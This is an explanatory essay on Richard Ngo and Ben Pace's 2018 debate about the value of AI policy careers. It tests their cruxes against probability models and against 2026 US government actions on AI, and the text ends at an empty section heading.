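# Richard Ngo and Ben Pace's 2018 debate on the value of AI policy careers

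## What did Ngo and Pace disagree about in 2018?

In 2018 Richard Ngo and Ben Pace publicly debated in Berkeley, California, how valuable it is for people to go into AI policy. Ngo was optimistic about such careers, while Pace was pessimistic. AI policy work here means research, advice, advocacy or government service that aims to improve how states and companies handle artificial intelligence. Ngo and Pace also included research on overall strategy. Both wanted to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

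The main record of the debate is Ngo's post *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*. He published it in November 2018 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, and on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Pace favored the alternatives mentioned in the title. He held that a few unusual projects do most of the good in the world and that government is a poor place to look for them. Ngo held that governments have a very large influence and that a well-prepared group could change what they do.

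### The debate and the post

The two met at the Berkeley REACH (Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub), a space in a group house that a local organiser had rented since March 2018. The organiser reported in *Reflections on Berkeley REACH* (2018) that regular events there drew 10 to 40 people.

They used double crux, a discussion method from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). A crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change your conclusion. A double crux is a crux that both sides share. CFAR explains the idea with a dispute over school uniforms. You believe A, that pupils should wear them, and your partner disagrees. Together you look for a statement B that you believe and your partner doesn't, where you would give up A if B were false and your partner would accept A if B were true. B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another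 by their clothes. To find B, you both define your terms, list your cruxes separately, compare lists, and then imagine B settled to check that your conclusions would change. CFAR counts finding B as progress even if you still disagree about it, because you now agree on what evidence would settle the dispute.

Ngo and Pace came nowhere near a double crux on the night. After a lot of further discussion, they arrived at what Ngo called "more general cruxes about where impact comes from". These fell short of what CFAR recommends, which is to find a crux more concrete than the original disagreement and, if that is still too abstract, to look beneath it for one that someone could research or test. Ngo and Pace stopped at questions such as how likely a technical solution to AI safety is, which nobody could look up in 2018.

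Ngo then wrote up both sides. Pace edited the text somewhat and endorsed the wording of the cruxes as broadly accurate, but didn't think it was a perfect argument or what he would have written with ten hours to work on it. He had hoped to publish a response but didn't find the time before LessWrong's moderators featured the post. He also cautioned that he was no expert in policy and had spent at most about 20 to 30 hours thinking about it as a career path. He spoke up anyway because he thought it useful for sceptics to state precisely why they doubt a plan, even when its supporters know far more about the details. Ngo called the post "intrinsically skewed" and admitted to spending many more words on the case for policy, so where Pace's argument looks thin, the summary may be the reason.

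### The debaters and the advice of the time

Ngo defended policy careers when he had just started a technical one. He had studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford, interned at the university's Future of Humanity Institute in the summer of 2018, and joined the AI company DeepMind as a research engineer that October, according to the dates in The Org's *Richard Ngo*. By the time of Filan's podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), he was working on AI governance at OpenAI. Pace, who also graduated in computer science from Oxford, is on the team behind LessWrong. He wrote on its staff page that he learned more from running an effective altruism conference at 19 than from his degree, which roughly fits his side of the debate.

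Readers considering an AI policy career already had a detailed guide by Miles Brundage, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. Brundage wrote it for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, and Wiblin (2017) introduced it to podcast listeners as a new guide that June, in *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*. In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, Brundage called policy just as important as technical safety research and relatively more neglected, and estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work dealt with the highly capable systems of the future. Brundage favoured research over advocacy for the time being, because advocates had few good proposals to promote. Brundage expected that putting long-term policy into practice would not become especially critical for years, and advised people to build up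 skills, contacts and experience until then. Brundage also advised them to be careful, since a clumsy advocate could do harm, for instance by persuading a government that AI offers a decisive advantage over its rivals and so feeding an arms race. 80,000 Hours now marks the guide as more than five years old and likely to be outdated.

Carrick Flynn, who recruited for the same institute, was blunter about the lack of immediate work. Flynn (2017), in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, argued that the questions of AI strategy were so entangled that most policy work had to wait until a few rare researchers had separated them. Flynn saw only three or perhaps four recommendations that were safe to make to governments: fund safety research, commit to a principle of the common good, avoid arms races and, more tentatively, set up joint international research projects. Flynn therefore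 expected most people, even very talented ones, to struggle to contribute directly, and advised them to seek influential positions, above all in the US federal government, and be ready to act at short notice once the direction became clear.

Flynn's post now has the words "No longer endorsed" directly under its title, and they apply to the whole post. Flynn added no reason or date, so a reader can't tell which part Flynn came to reject, or whether this had happened by the time of the debate. Some readers had objected to the waiting from the start. One argued that people less careful about the public good would fill the gap and gain the standing that comes from being early. Another doubted that clever outsiders could work out strategy by theorising about complex organisations, and thought they would learn more by working inside them. Both objections favour entering institutions sooner.

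Brundage and Flynn agreed on the broad plan of preparing now and using influence later. That plan helps only if influence over institutions turns out to be what is lacking and there is enough time to acquire it. Ngo and Pace disagreed on both points.

### Finding a solution, or using it well

Ngo traced much of the dispute to where the bottleneck in AI safety lies. Ngo thought researchers would probably find a technical solution, meaning a way to make very capable AI behave as people intend. But he thought most solutions would still require careful oversight, and put the chance of getting it at "maybe 50-50". Pace thought a solution was unlikely, but expected people to implement it well if anyone found one.

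A small model makes the consequence for careers visible. Let T be the chance that someone finds a technical solution, and I the chance that people use it well once they have it. Then

P(good outcome) = T × I

Adding ten percentage points to I raises the result by 0.1 × T, and adding ten points to T raises it by 0.1 × I. Only the 0.5 in the table is Ngo's figure. Neither debater gave the other values of T and I, which illustrate "probable" and "improbable".

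| | T | I | T × I | Gain from ten points more on I | Gain from ten points more on T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A view like Ngo's | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| A view like Pace's | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The rule is to work on the lower factor. If policy work improves I and technical research improves T, each man's advice follows from his own estimates, so they could disagree without either having made a mistake in reasoning.

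The Pace-like preference is much stronger than the Ngo-like one. On the Ngo-like numbers, a point of I is worth 1.6 times as much as a point of T, so someone with a modest talent for technical research might still do better there. On the Pace-like numbers, a point of T is worth nine times as much as a point of I, and few people are nine times better suited to policy. Someone who gave the two views equal weight would expect a gain of 0.045 from ten points on I and 0.07 from ten points on T, and would lean towards technical work. That result depends on invented inputs and on the assumption that adding ten points takes the same effort everywhere, which is surely false. If T is only 0.1 because the problem is very hard, raising it to 0.2 means doubling humanity's chance of solving it, and a single career may barely change that chance.

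Ngo and Pace may also have meant different things by a solution. If only a complete and easily applied method counts, T is low and I is high, because such a method is hard to find but easy to use well. If methods that work only under constant supervision also count, T is higher and I is lower. Part of the gap between Ngo and Pace could therefore be a difference of definition, which CFAR tells people to resolve before they look for cruxes. Definitions probably don't explain the whole gap, because Ngo also reported that they disagreed about how soon and how suddenly advanced AI would arrive.

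A more serious weakness of the model is that it assumes policy affects only I. Governments can pay for safety research, the first item on Flynn's short list, and that raises T. They might also slow AI development and give researchers more time. One reader of Ngo's post pointed out that the time available depends heavily on the decisions of the companies and militaries that might build advanced AI, and that nobody was putting much pressure on them to decide well. If policy can give researchers more time, Pace's pessimism about a technical solution becomes a reason to go into policy, because each point of T is worth so much under his estimates.

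Governments might even prevent the AI from being built. Let B be the chance that someone builds it, and count a world without it as a good outcome for as long as that lasts. The formula becomes

P(good outcome) = 1 − B × (1 − T × I)

With T = 0.1 and I = 0.9, lowering B by 0.1 adds 0.091, slightly more than raising T by 0.1 does. With T = 0.8 and I = 0.5, the same reduction in B adds 0.06. Pace could still answer that governments are too slow and conventional to do this, but a low estimate of T doesn't support that claim about governments.

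### Timelines and takeoff

Ngo also gave more credence than Pace to long timelines and slow takeoff. Timelines are estimates of how long it will take to build AI with general human-level ability. Takeoff is the transition from roughly that level to far stronger AI, which is slow if it takes years and fast if it takes much less time. Ngo thought these beliefs affected how important it is to have influence over governments.

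Timelines affect how senior someone entering policy would be when the important decisions are made. A graduate who joined a ministry in 2018 at 23 might be running an office by 2043, at 48, but not by 2028, at 33. Takeoff speed affects whether officials will listen. Ngo expected AI systems weaker than humans to cause political and economic shocks, after which governments would turn to their advisers. A slow takeoff leaves time for this, but in a fast one the strongest systems might arrive before any shock had got a government's attention. Ngo's hopes depended on both long timelines and a slow takeoff, and Ngo spoke of policy researchers having "several decades" to prepare.

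Short timelines also weaken the case for Pace's alternatives. He complained that short-term thinking in politics prevents anyone from building a new institution over ten years or more, but short timelines may not leave ten years for such a project either. Policy work could also still be worthwhile for some people. Flynn had warned that the window for action might be narrow, and concluded that having people already in position would be extremely valuable. A belief in short timelines therefore counts mostly against starting a long policy career in a junior role. An experienced official who takes up AI may have more to offer, though the 2018 post has little about such people.

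The debate was reposted on the EA Forum years later as part of the *LW4EA* reading series. A commenter there sided with Ngo and attributed the disagreement to different views on timelines, takeoff speeds and sources of risk.

### A broad community or a narrow one

Finally, Ngo wanted the community of people working on existential risk to be broader and more diverse, while Pace wanted it to be narrower and more committed. Ngo argued that many able people work much better within a system than outside it. Some would do well in a doctoral programme on AI safety but could not teach themselves research from scratch, as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had done. Others could run an excellent policy research group but would make poor startup founders. Ngo said he was one of these people and wanted them to have a "default" path to impact, though he conceded that an easy path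 removes some of the pressure to be enterprising.

Pace and Ngo may have been answering different questions. Pace's advice suits someone with a real chance of founding something exceptional, for whom a steady job in a ministry would be a waste. Ngo had in mind people whose realistic alternative to a policy job is a failed startup or no work on the problem at all. If so, the value of a default path depends on how many people of each kind there are and how many potential founders it would draw away, but neither debater estimated these numbers.

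They agreed that policy is much more valuable for someone who thinks very strategically and unconventionally about it. But Pace worried that people who spend years working their way up through a government, surrounded by its incentives and ideas of prestige, would lose the ability to think that way.

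## If a few efforts have most of the impact, is policy the wrong career?

Pace's doubts about government followed from a general view of how people change the world. He thought small groups can now have far more extreme effects than they could before the industrial revolution, so people should train themselves to pursue high-variance strategies, plans that will probably fail but might succeed enormously. He thought AI policy is a poor place to find such plans or to learn how to look for them. Ngo disagreed with all of this to varying degrees.

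### Heavy tails

In a heavy-tailed distribution, rare extreme outcomes make up much of the total. Wealth, unlike height, has a heavy tail. The richest people own millions of times as much as the typical person, while even the tallest people are less than twice the average height.

The Pareto distribution shows how strong the effect can be. If m is the smallest possible outcome, the chance that an outcome exceeds x is

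P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

A lower index α makes extreme outcomes more common. To be in the top fraction p, an outcome must exceed m × p^(−1/α), and the outcomes above any cut-off average α/(α − 1) times that cut-off. Multiply this average by p, divide by the overall average of αm/(α − 1), and you have the top group's share of the total:

share of the top fraction p = p^(1 − 1/α), for α above 1

With α = 1.16, the top 20% hold 80% of the total and the top 1% hold about 53%. The average is four times the median, and nine people in ten fall below the average. If careers followed this pattern, advice aimed at a typical result would overlook most of the good that people do. With α = 3, the top 1% would hold less than 5%.

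Pace gave many examples of heavy tails. The internet lets a few people reach the whole world quickly. Start-up valuations and the effects of global health programmes are very skewed, and two donors had given effective altruism more money than everyone else combined. Google and Wikipedia changed how people look things up, and Facebook could swing elections. Two books, the fan novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, had led many readers to change their plans. But Pace chose these examples after they had succeeded, so they don't show how the average attempt turns out.

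*How much do people differ in productivity?* (80,000 Hours, 2021) supports him only for some occupations. Among founders backed by the start-up programme Y Combinator, about 1% held 80% of the equity, but in many ordinary jobs the top 1% produced 3–4% of the output. Some very competitive fields lie in between. *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, 2026) covers German fighter aces of the Second World War, American scientists competing for grants, and Olympic swimmers and fencers. Over the full record of each group, a lognormal distribution, which has a heavy tail but a less extreme one than a power law (the Pareto type of pattern), fitted the top results better. The aces had a mean of 30 credited victories and a median of 16, so the mean was about twice the median, compared with four times in the Pareto example.

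Past results also depend partly on luck, so 80,000 Hours expects predictable differences to be smaller than the differences in past records. A lottery, for example, has very unequal results even though every ticket starts with the same chance. They found the clearest signs of predictability in science, where scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later publications. Pace's argument could still hold if luck plays a large role, because a lottery is worth entering if the average prize is large enough. But he would need to estimate that average, including failures, and he didn't.

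### Replacement effects

Ngo accepted that success had become much more heavy-tailed, but denied that we could infer much from this about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the person or project. If Facebook hadn't become the leading social network, MySpace would have. Leibniz also invented calculus, so we would have had it without Newton. Someone's impact is smaller when another person would have done much the same thing, which is called the replacement effect. Global markets and network effects make this effect more important, since a slightly better product can now earn vastly more than its rival while doing only slightly more good.

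Suppose a platform does 1,000 units of good, but a rival would have done 950 if the platform didn't exist. The platform's founders have added 50 units. A project that does 100 units of good, and that nobody else would have attempted, adds twice as much, even though the platform does ten times as much good in total.

The result depends heavily on how valuable the rival would have been. In the example, the platform beats the small project if the rival would have been worth less than 900. One commenter thought start-ups less replaceable than scientific discoveries because of founder effects, early choices that become hard to reverse. An app might attract a particular audience through some feature, come to depend on that audience for its profits, and then be unable to drop the feature. A different early choice might have led to an equally large company with a very different effect on its users.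 The commenter wasn't sure how much weight to give the idea because the examples they had found were mostly trivial, such as Yahoo's cluttered homepage and Google's plain one. Ngo's view has some historical support. According to the essay *Timing Technology*, many start-ups had a long list of failed predecessors with much the same idea, and often several competitors as well. But where the predecessors failed, the founders who succeeded may at least have made the product available some years earlier.

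The same test applies to policy careers. A ministry will fill a vacancy whether or not you apply. If you would do 100 units of good in the post and the runner-up would do 90, you add 10, plus whatever good the runner-up does in another job instead. Ngo's objection to Pace's examples therefore also applies to much of the career advice Ngo was defending. The objection is weaker if the runner-up has different aims. Someone who cares about existential risk might do 100 units of good on that problem, while an equally able official with no interest in it would do 5. Policy work then looks most valuable in posts that allow real discretion and where the other candidates wouldn't have pursued the same goal.

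Some evidence suggests that it matters who holds a post. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, an article in the *American Economic Review*, examined 16 million public purchases in Russia and found that the officials and organisations in charge accounted for 39% of the variation in the prices paid for narrowly defined items. That figure combines people with their organisations, so the officials' own share must be smaller, and buying supplies cheaply is a very different task from deciding how to regulate AI.

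Counterfactual reasoning also makes it hard to speak of anyone's share of the total impact. Suppose a law needs a researcher to design it and a minister to champion it, and would fail without either. Each then has a counterfactual impact equal to that of the whole law, so their impacts add up to twice the law's. The essay *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution* (2024) similarly doubted that impact can be assigned to individuals at all, since results depend on everyone who contributed before and after. The writer later softened the conclusions, and had always accepted that comparing two particular actions can be useful. Someone choosing a career needs only that comparison, so the objection weakens claims like "the top 1% have half the impact" more than it affects the choice.

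Ngo also argued that extreme successes hadn't transformed the world much. He said Western societies had changed little in fifty years apart from information technology, and that even IT had done little for labour productivity. A commenter objected that many economists credit IT with much of the revival in American productivity growth from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, citing David Romer's textbook and the economist Robert Gordon, who is otherwise a pessimist about growth. Ngo retracted the claim two days after publishing the post. He thought he had been influenced by reading about the "productivity paradox" of the 1970s and 1980s, and hadn't known of the later rise. The commenter didn't think the point mattered much to the larger dispute, which seems right, because computers could have raised productivity a great deal even if each computer company was easy to replace.

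### High-variance strategies

Pace called it "insane" to recommend safe, low-risk strategies in a heavy-tailed world. He argued that human intuitions developed in small groups and serve us badly when a project might affect millions. People dislike risk and barely feel the difference between a large benefit and an enormous one. They also get used to new technology and stop asking what else it makes possible. He thought hardly anyone was considering whether to build a platform as successful as Facebook but designed for intellectual progress, or trying to improve institutions such as science on a large scale. He cited the Open Philanthropy Project as a model. It was a grantmaker that had moved from safe bets towards "hits-based giving", which accepts many failures for the sake of a few great successes.

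Ngo replied that entrepreneurs already take such risks and try to reach millions of people, often before they know how to make money, so they have probably tried most routes to large-scale influence. This argument is weakest for the projects Pace had in mind. A platform that improved scientific debate might never attract millions of users, so an entrepreneur looking for scale would pass it over.

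Ngo's better reply was that a high-impact goal doesn't require a high-variance strategy. The founders of a start-up with a crazy idea shouldn't also run it in a crazy way. They should probably join Y Combinator, raise venture capital and follow the standard advice. Reducing existential risk was also an unusual goal, but people could pursue it the way successful movements usually do, with dedicated activists, good research, money, public support and political influence. Ngo thought the movement most lacked the last two, and he was more optimistic about gaining political influence.

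Ngo admitted a tension in his views. He doubted that small groups often have great influence, but he believed that the few people working on existential risk did. He tentatively compared them to investors who make a fortune from one good insight and then do no better than anyone else. By this reasoning, spotting a neglected problem is poor evidence that you can also found an exceptional company. It is equally poor evidence that you can navigate a government, though Ngo didn't mention this.

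Pace's advice also assumes that failed projects mostly do nothing. A project with a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of good, and otherwise no effect, is worth 10 units on average. If it also has a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, the average falls to zero. One commenter thought that small groups of passionate people had often changed the world for the worse, usually without foreseeing it. Ngo largely agreed, and suggested revolutions, campaigns against genetically engineered crops and "perhaps also OpenAI", where he later worked, as examples. He doubted only that small groups had created many dangerous technologies that wouldn't have appeared anyway. The reply was that political action offers clearer cases, since the First World War might not have happened, or might have taken another form, without the Black Hand, a Serbian secret society. Bold policy projects are evidently no safer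 than bold start-ups.

Another commenter suggested that the value of variance depends on how well things are going. Perhaps humanity only needs to do well enough to survive, and doing better adds little. *Another take on high variance strategies* (MacIver, 2014) gives the example of an election, where you don't care how many votes you get as long as you win. Suppose success means a score above 0, and the score follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), with a standard deviation that measures its spread.

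| Average score | Chance of success, standard deviation 1 | Chance of success, standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 84% | 69% |
| −1 | 16% | 31% |

Doubling the spread lowers the chance of passing for those who expect to pass and raises it for those who expect to fail. The commenter wrote that this might be a simple crux between Ngo and Pace if Ngo thought humanity was above the line and Pace thought it was below. But Ngo probably didn't think humanity was above it, because in this model that means having a better than even chance, and he gave careful oversight alone only even odds.

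The reply to this comment was that lowering the risk is worthwhile at any level, and the model supports this. Raising the average by half a point increases the chance of success from 84% to 93% in the better situation and from 16% to 31% in the worse one. In the worse situation, doubling the spread gives the same increase. So even a pessimist can do as much good with a dull project that reliably improves the odds as with a gamble.

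The same reply conceded that the current level of risk could still matter if projects sometimes backfire. For example, a project might either halve the risk or double it. If the risk starts at 32%, the project lowers the average risk only if it succeeds more than two times in three. If the risk starts at 80%, the project only has to succeed more than one time in three, because the risk can't rise above 100%. People who think disaster is very likely therefore have more reason to gamble, but only if they are right about the odds.

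### Big wins and bad habits in policy

Pace didn't expect to find "highly exploitable strategies" in institutions as slow and conventional as governments. Senior political people had told him about large plans, such as those for infrastructure or foreign aid, that collapsed when public opinion shifted or their party lost power. He complained of short-term thinking, which he blamed on election cycles and media coverage. The years it takes to reach an important post could also leave people specialised in the wrong thing or cause value drift, a gradual change in what they care about.

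Pace also distrusted respectable credentials. He argued that a master's degree in public policy sounds sensible and safe, so it can't be a sign that someone will do "a million times more impactful" work than the median person. He was right about this, because a qualification held by thousands of people can't distinguish one exceptional person from the rest. But he also treated signs of safe choices as evidence against value. That would be justified only if exceptional people avoided such degrees more often than others do, and Pace gave no evidence of this.

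Ngo worried less about bad habits because like-minded policy researchers can work in clusters and help one another avoid them. He said he would worry more if they were spread out. That is a good answer for a research institute, but a civil servant may be the only person in the department who thinks about existential risk. People in a cluster can also reinforce one another's mistakes as well as their shared goals.

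The stories about collapsed plans don't clearly support Pace, because they show that policy projects often fail, and he was happy to accept frequent failure elsewhere. Advocacy may be a high-variance strategy. An article in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* describes politics as nonlinear, so that an effort which seems to be failing can suddenly succeed. *Betting on the Tortoise* (2024), by the consultancy Bridgespan, reports that under 5% of philanthropy's largest gifts go to policy work, although funders who commit to it say it offers the best return on investment. Those funders have an obvious reason to think well of their own choice. GiveWell (2013), a charity evaluator, found that the largest claimed policy successes were generally the hardest to assess, so it is difficult to say how unequal the results of policy projects are.

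Pace's point about slowness has better support. In the draft working paper *From Research to Policy*, Bradford, Lepper and colleagues (2026) followed 528 US government grants, mostly for trials in education. They estimate that 70% will eventually lead to a citation in a government policy document, after an average of 8.2 years.

Citations also give a rough measure of how unequal influence is. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) traced 230,737 papers that international organisations cited between 2015 and 2023. In climate modelling, 0.62% of the cited scientists produced 30% of the cited papers. In data science and AI, 3.5% produced the same share. Both fields are less concentrated than the Pareto example, in which groups of those sizes would hold about 50% and 63%. But the figures leave out scientists whom no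 policy document cites, and counting them would make influence look more unequal. A cited paper also may not have changed any decision, and without that paper an official might have cited a similar one.

Publishing a lot doesn't guarantee influence. *The selective use of physics knowledge in policy* (2026) reports that, in physics, the institutions that publish the most policy documents are on average no more influential than others of their type. Agreement between parties may help more. In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) found that only 6.7% of the papers they studied were cited by both sides of American politics. Think-tank documents that used such papers received 37% more policy citations than comparable documents, though the study can't show that the papers were the cause. In computer science, papers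 cited by both sides were only 20–25% as common as chance would predict. An AI researcher whose work appeals to only one party may therefore lose influence at the next election, much as Pace's contacts described.

Personal standing seems to matter too. Asatani and colleagues paired papers by the most influential climate modellers with papers by others on nearly identical subjects. Policy documents cited 50% of the influential modellers' papers and 28% of the others. Some of the gap may reflect better research, since the pairs matched in topic but not necessarily in quality. But Asatani and colleagues suggest that close relationships with policymakers may explain the influential modellers' advantage. More than a third of them had helped write reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. If the suggestion is right, the years of conventional work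 that Pace saw as a danger to clear thinking also help researchers get heard.

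## Could prepared policy experts influence governments?

Pace doubted slow, conventional institutions, so Ngo had to explain why a small movement should expect a government to listen to it. He answered that governments can do more than anyone else, that people worried about existential risk were well placed to influence them, and that a crisis would eventually send officials looking for advice. He thought AI companies would listen too. His view can now be tested against what the US government did between June and September 2026, when it issued an executive order on advanced AI, forced a company to withdraw two models, and published an accord with six AI companies.

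### Ngo's case for influence

Governments operate on a huge scale and can compel people to obey, so Ngo thought a single new law could be one of the rare, extreme successes that Pace was looking for. His examples from the past half-century were the eradication of smallpox and polio (though polio still circulates), space technology and the internet. He also gave Asian leaders such as Deng Xiaoping and Lee Kuan Yew some credit for the fall in poverty. A commenter replied that those leaders had mostly undone bad policies, and that communism shows how much harm governments can do.

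These examples show that governments matter, but not that an outsider could have steered them. Another commenter gave a better example in Jean Monnet, a French official who had a framework ready when the chance came to create the forerunners of the European Union.

Ngo thought the movement's chances of gaining influence were "pretty good" because its members were able and committed, had ties to leading universities and technology companies, and in some cases probably had friends who would reach high office. The movement could also afford lobbyists. It lacked mass support, but he didn't think it needed this for targeted changes that "pull the rope sideways", meaning changes that meet little resistance because they fall outside the tug-of-war between political parties. He admitted that nobody knew which changes to seek, and took this as a reason to do more policy research.

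Ngo took the crisis argument from the economist Milton Friedman, who argued that what governments do in a crisis depends on the "ideas that are lying around". The Institute of Economic Affairs, a London think tank, had promoted free-market ideas for more than twenty years before Margaret Thatcher took them up. Ngo expected a similar opportunity "in a few decades", when AI systems less capable than humans might cause mass unemployment, large security breaches or more destructive weapons. He thought governments would panic and advisers who had prepared would have real influence. But Ngo chose the Institute as an example after it had succeeded, just as Pace had chosen Facebook, and Thatcher was already sympathetic to its ideas.

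One reader worried that the same mechanism could produce bad laws. If an AI weapon or a commercial product killed people, public anger could push a government to act hastily, and the resulting law might be no better than existing laws on computer crime. That is a reason to have good proposals ready, but officials may not wait to read them.

### The shock came early

The crisis argument requires three things: AI causes a shock, the government acts, and people who prepared in advance shape the action. The chance of all three is

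P(experts shape policy) = P(shock) × P(action, given a shock) × P(experts shape it, given action)

Suppose that in 2018 you had put these probabilities at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.05. Seeing a shock and a response would raise the product to 0.2. If you then looked at who wrote the response and lowered the last probability to 0.05, the product would fall back to 0.05.

The shock came less than eight years later, in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with bank executives. This was close to Ngo's example of security breaches, although officials were alarmed by what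 the model could do, not by an actual attack.

The Trump administration also changed course. Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) recounts that it had earlier cut money and staff at its main civilian cybersecurity agency. By May it had drafted an order asking companies to share their strongest models at least 90 days before release. Trump cancelled the signing on May 21, then signed a weaker version on June 2. The final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets companies voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. It rules out using the section that contains this provision to create a mandatory licence.

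### Who shaped the response?

Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had persuaded the White House to call off the first version of the order, which OpenAI supported. In WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, unnamed officials and other sources credit the order's revival to White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and national cyber director Sean Cairncross. Trump approved the order once he felt that enough of the industry accepted a 30-day window.

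None of these people resembles the adviser Ngo had in mind, someone who had spent decades studying which AI policies would work. Cairncross, for example, had been chief operating officer of the Republican National Committee, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026). But journalists tend to name the powerful people involved. Unnamed aides drafted the final wording, and some may have known the policy literature well.

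An outside proposal did resemble the order. In May the James Madison Institute, a think tank, described a suggestion by the policy analysts Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that companies share models with important new capabilities a few weeks before release. Ball and Frazier wanted the models to go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office. The order has a similar waiting period but has the National Security Agency decide which models are covered. Ball called the order a mistake, partly because the testing rules would be classified. So a similar idea was available, but there is no sign that Ball and Frazier shaped the order.

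CAISI provides a more direct test of Ngo's plan to have experts already in post. In April, the month of the Mythos announcement, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead it. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department then replaced Burns with Chris Fall during onboarding. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote that Burns was removed four days into his tenure and that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards his former employer. Ngo had counted ties to technology companies as an advantage. If those people are right, Burns lost the job because of the same tie that gave him his expertise.

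CAISI's role then shrank. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) noted that the June order gave it no role. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its tests of advanced models. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) cited reports that the White House had removed Fall as well.

Officials also acted without an agreed procedure. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans, so it withdrew both models from everyone. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, linked the order to an Amazon report about a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the technique had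 exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. According to Saunders's *AIPolitics 21*, Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the government's request to fix the problem or pull the model.

Two days earlier, Anthropic had publicly asked for a legal process under which the government could block unsafe models, but the government blocked a model without one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because officials had not relied on a formal test or agreed threshold. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called export-control law a strained fit. The Biden administration had prepared a rule that would have created a control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but this work was of little use to the next administration because Trump's Commerce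 Department had rescinded the rule in May 2025.

The reader who warned about hasty legislation in 2018 was largely right about this episode. But the government lifted the ban on June 30, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026), and a bad statute would have been much harder to undo.

The September accord is a clearer case of someone bringing a proposal at the right moment, but that person was Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, cites a source who said Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before the signing. He then drafted it, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The six companies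 made voluntary promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight.

Advocates may still have had an indirect effect, since Representative Lori Trahan and others had called for independent audits of AI companies before the accord included them. If these calls did influence the accord, Ngo's mechanism worked in a weak form, because the accord adopted the idea of audits but a company chief decided what they would require.

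### Experts, industry and the race with China

The best evidence for Ngo comes from October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces much of the work on the restrictions to people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker whose risk-taking Pace had admired, funded the think tank and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

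These people had prepared, held relevant posts and helped to produce a major policy. They did so a month before the release of ChatGPT, without the public panic that Ngo expected to be necessary. *Transformer* has an interest in this history, since its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

It is less clear that the policy reduced existential risk, since people can influence a government and still make the problem worse. The policy's supporters wanted to keep China from reaching human-level AI first, and Brundage had warned in his career guide that talk of a decisive advantage could feed an arms race.

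Companies had been preparing their own ideas for just as long. When senators questioned Zuckerberg in 2018 after a privacy scandal, he warned that restrictions would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones. Opponents of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill to require safety testing, made the same argument, with funding from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The policy researcher Samm Sacks told *Transformer* it was "an open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done.

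Trump gave that reason when he cancelled the May signing. He said he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. This is good evidence that the story affected the timing and strength of the order. It doesn't prove that companies gave him the idea, because China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The story can also be used to support different policies, since Biden's officials used it to justify withholding chips and Trump's used it to justify selling American technology as widely as possible.

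Ngo's hope of pulling the rope sideways depended on few people caring about the change, which was plausible in 2018. By 2026, some of the world's richest companies cared a great deal about any rule that might delay a release, and their executives could phone the president.

### What money can buy

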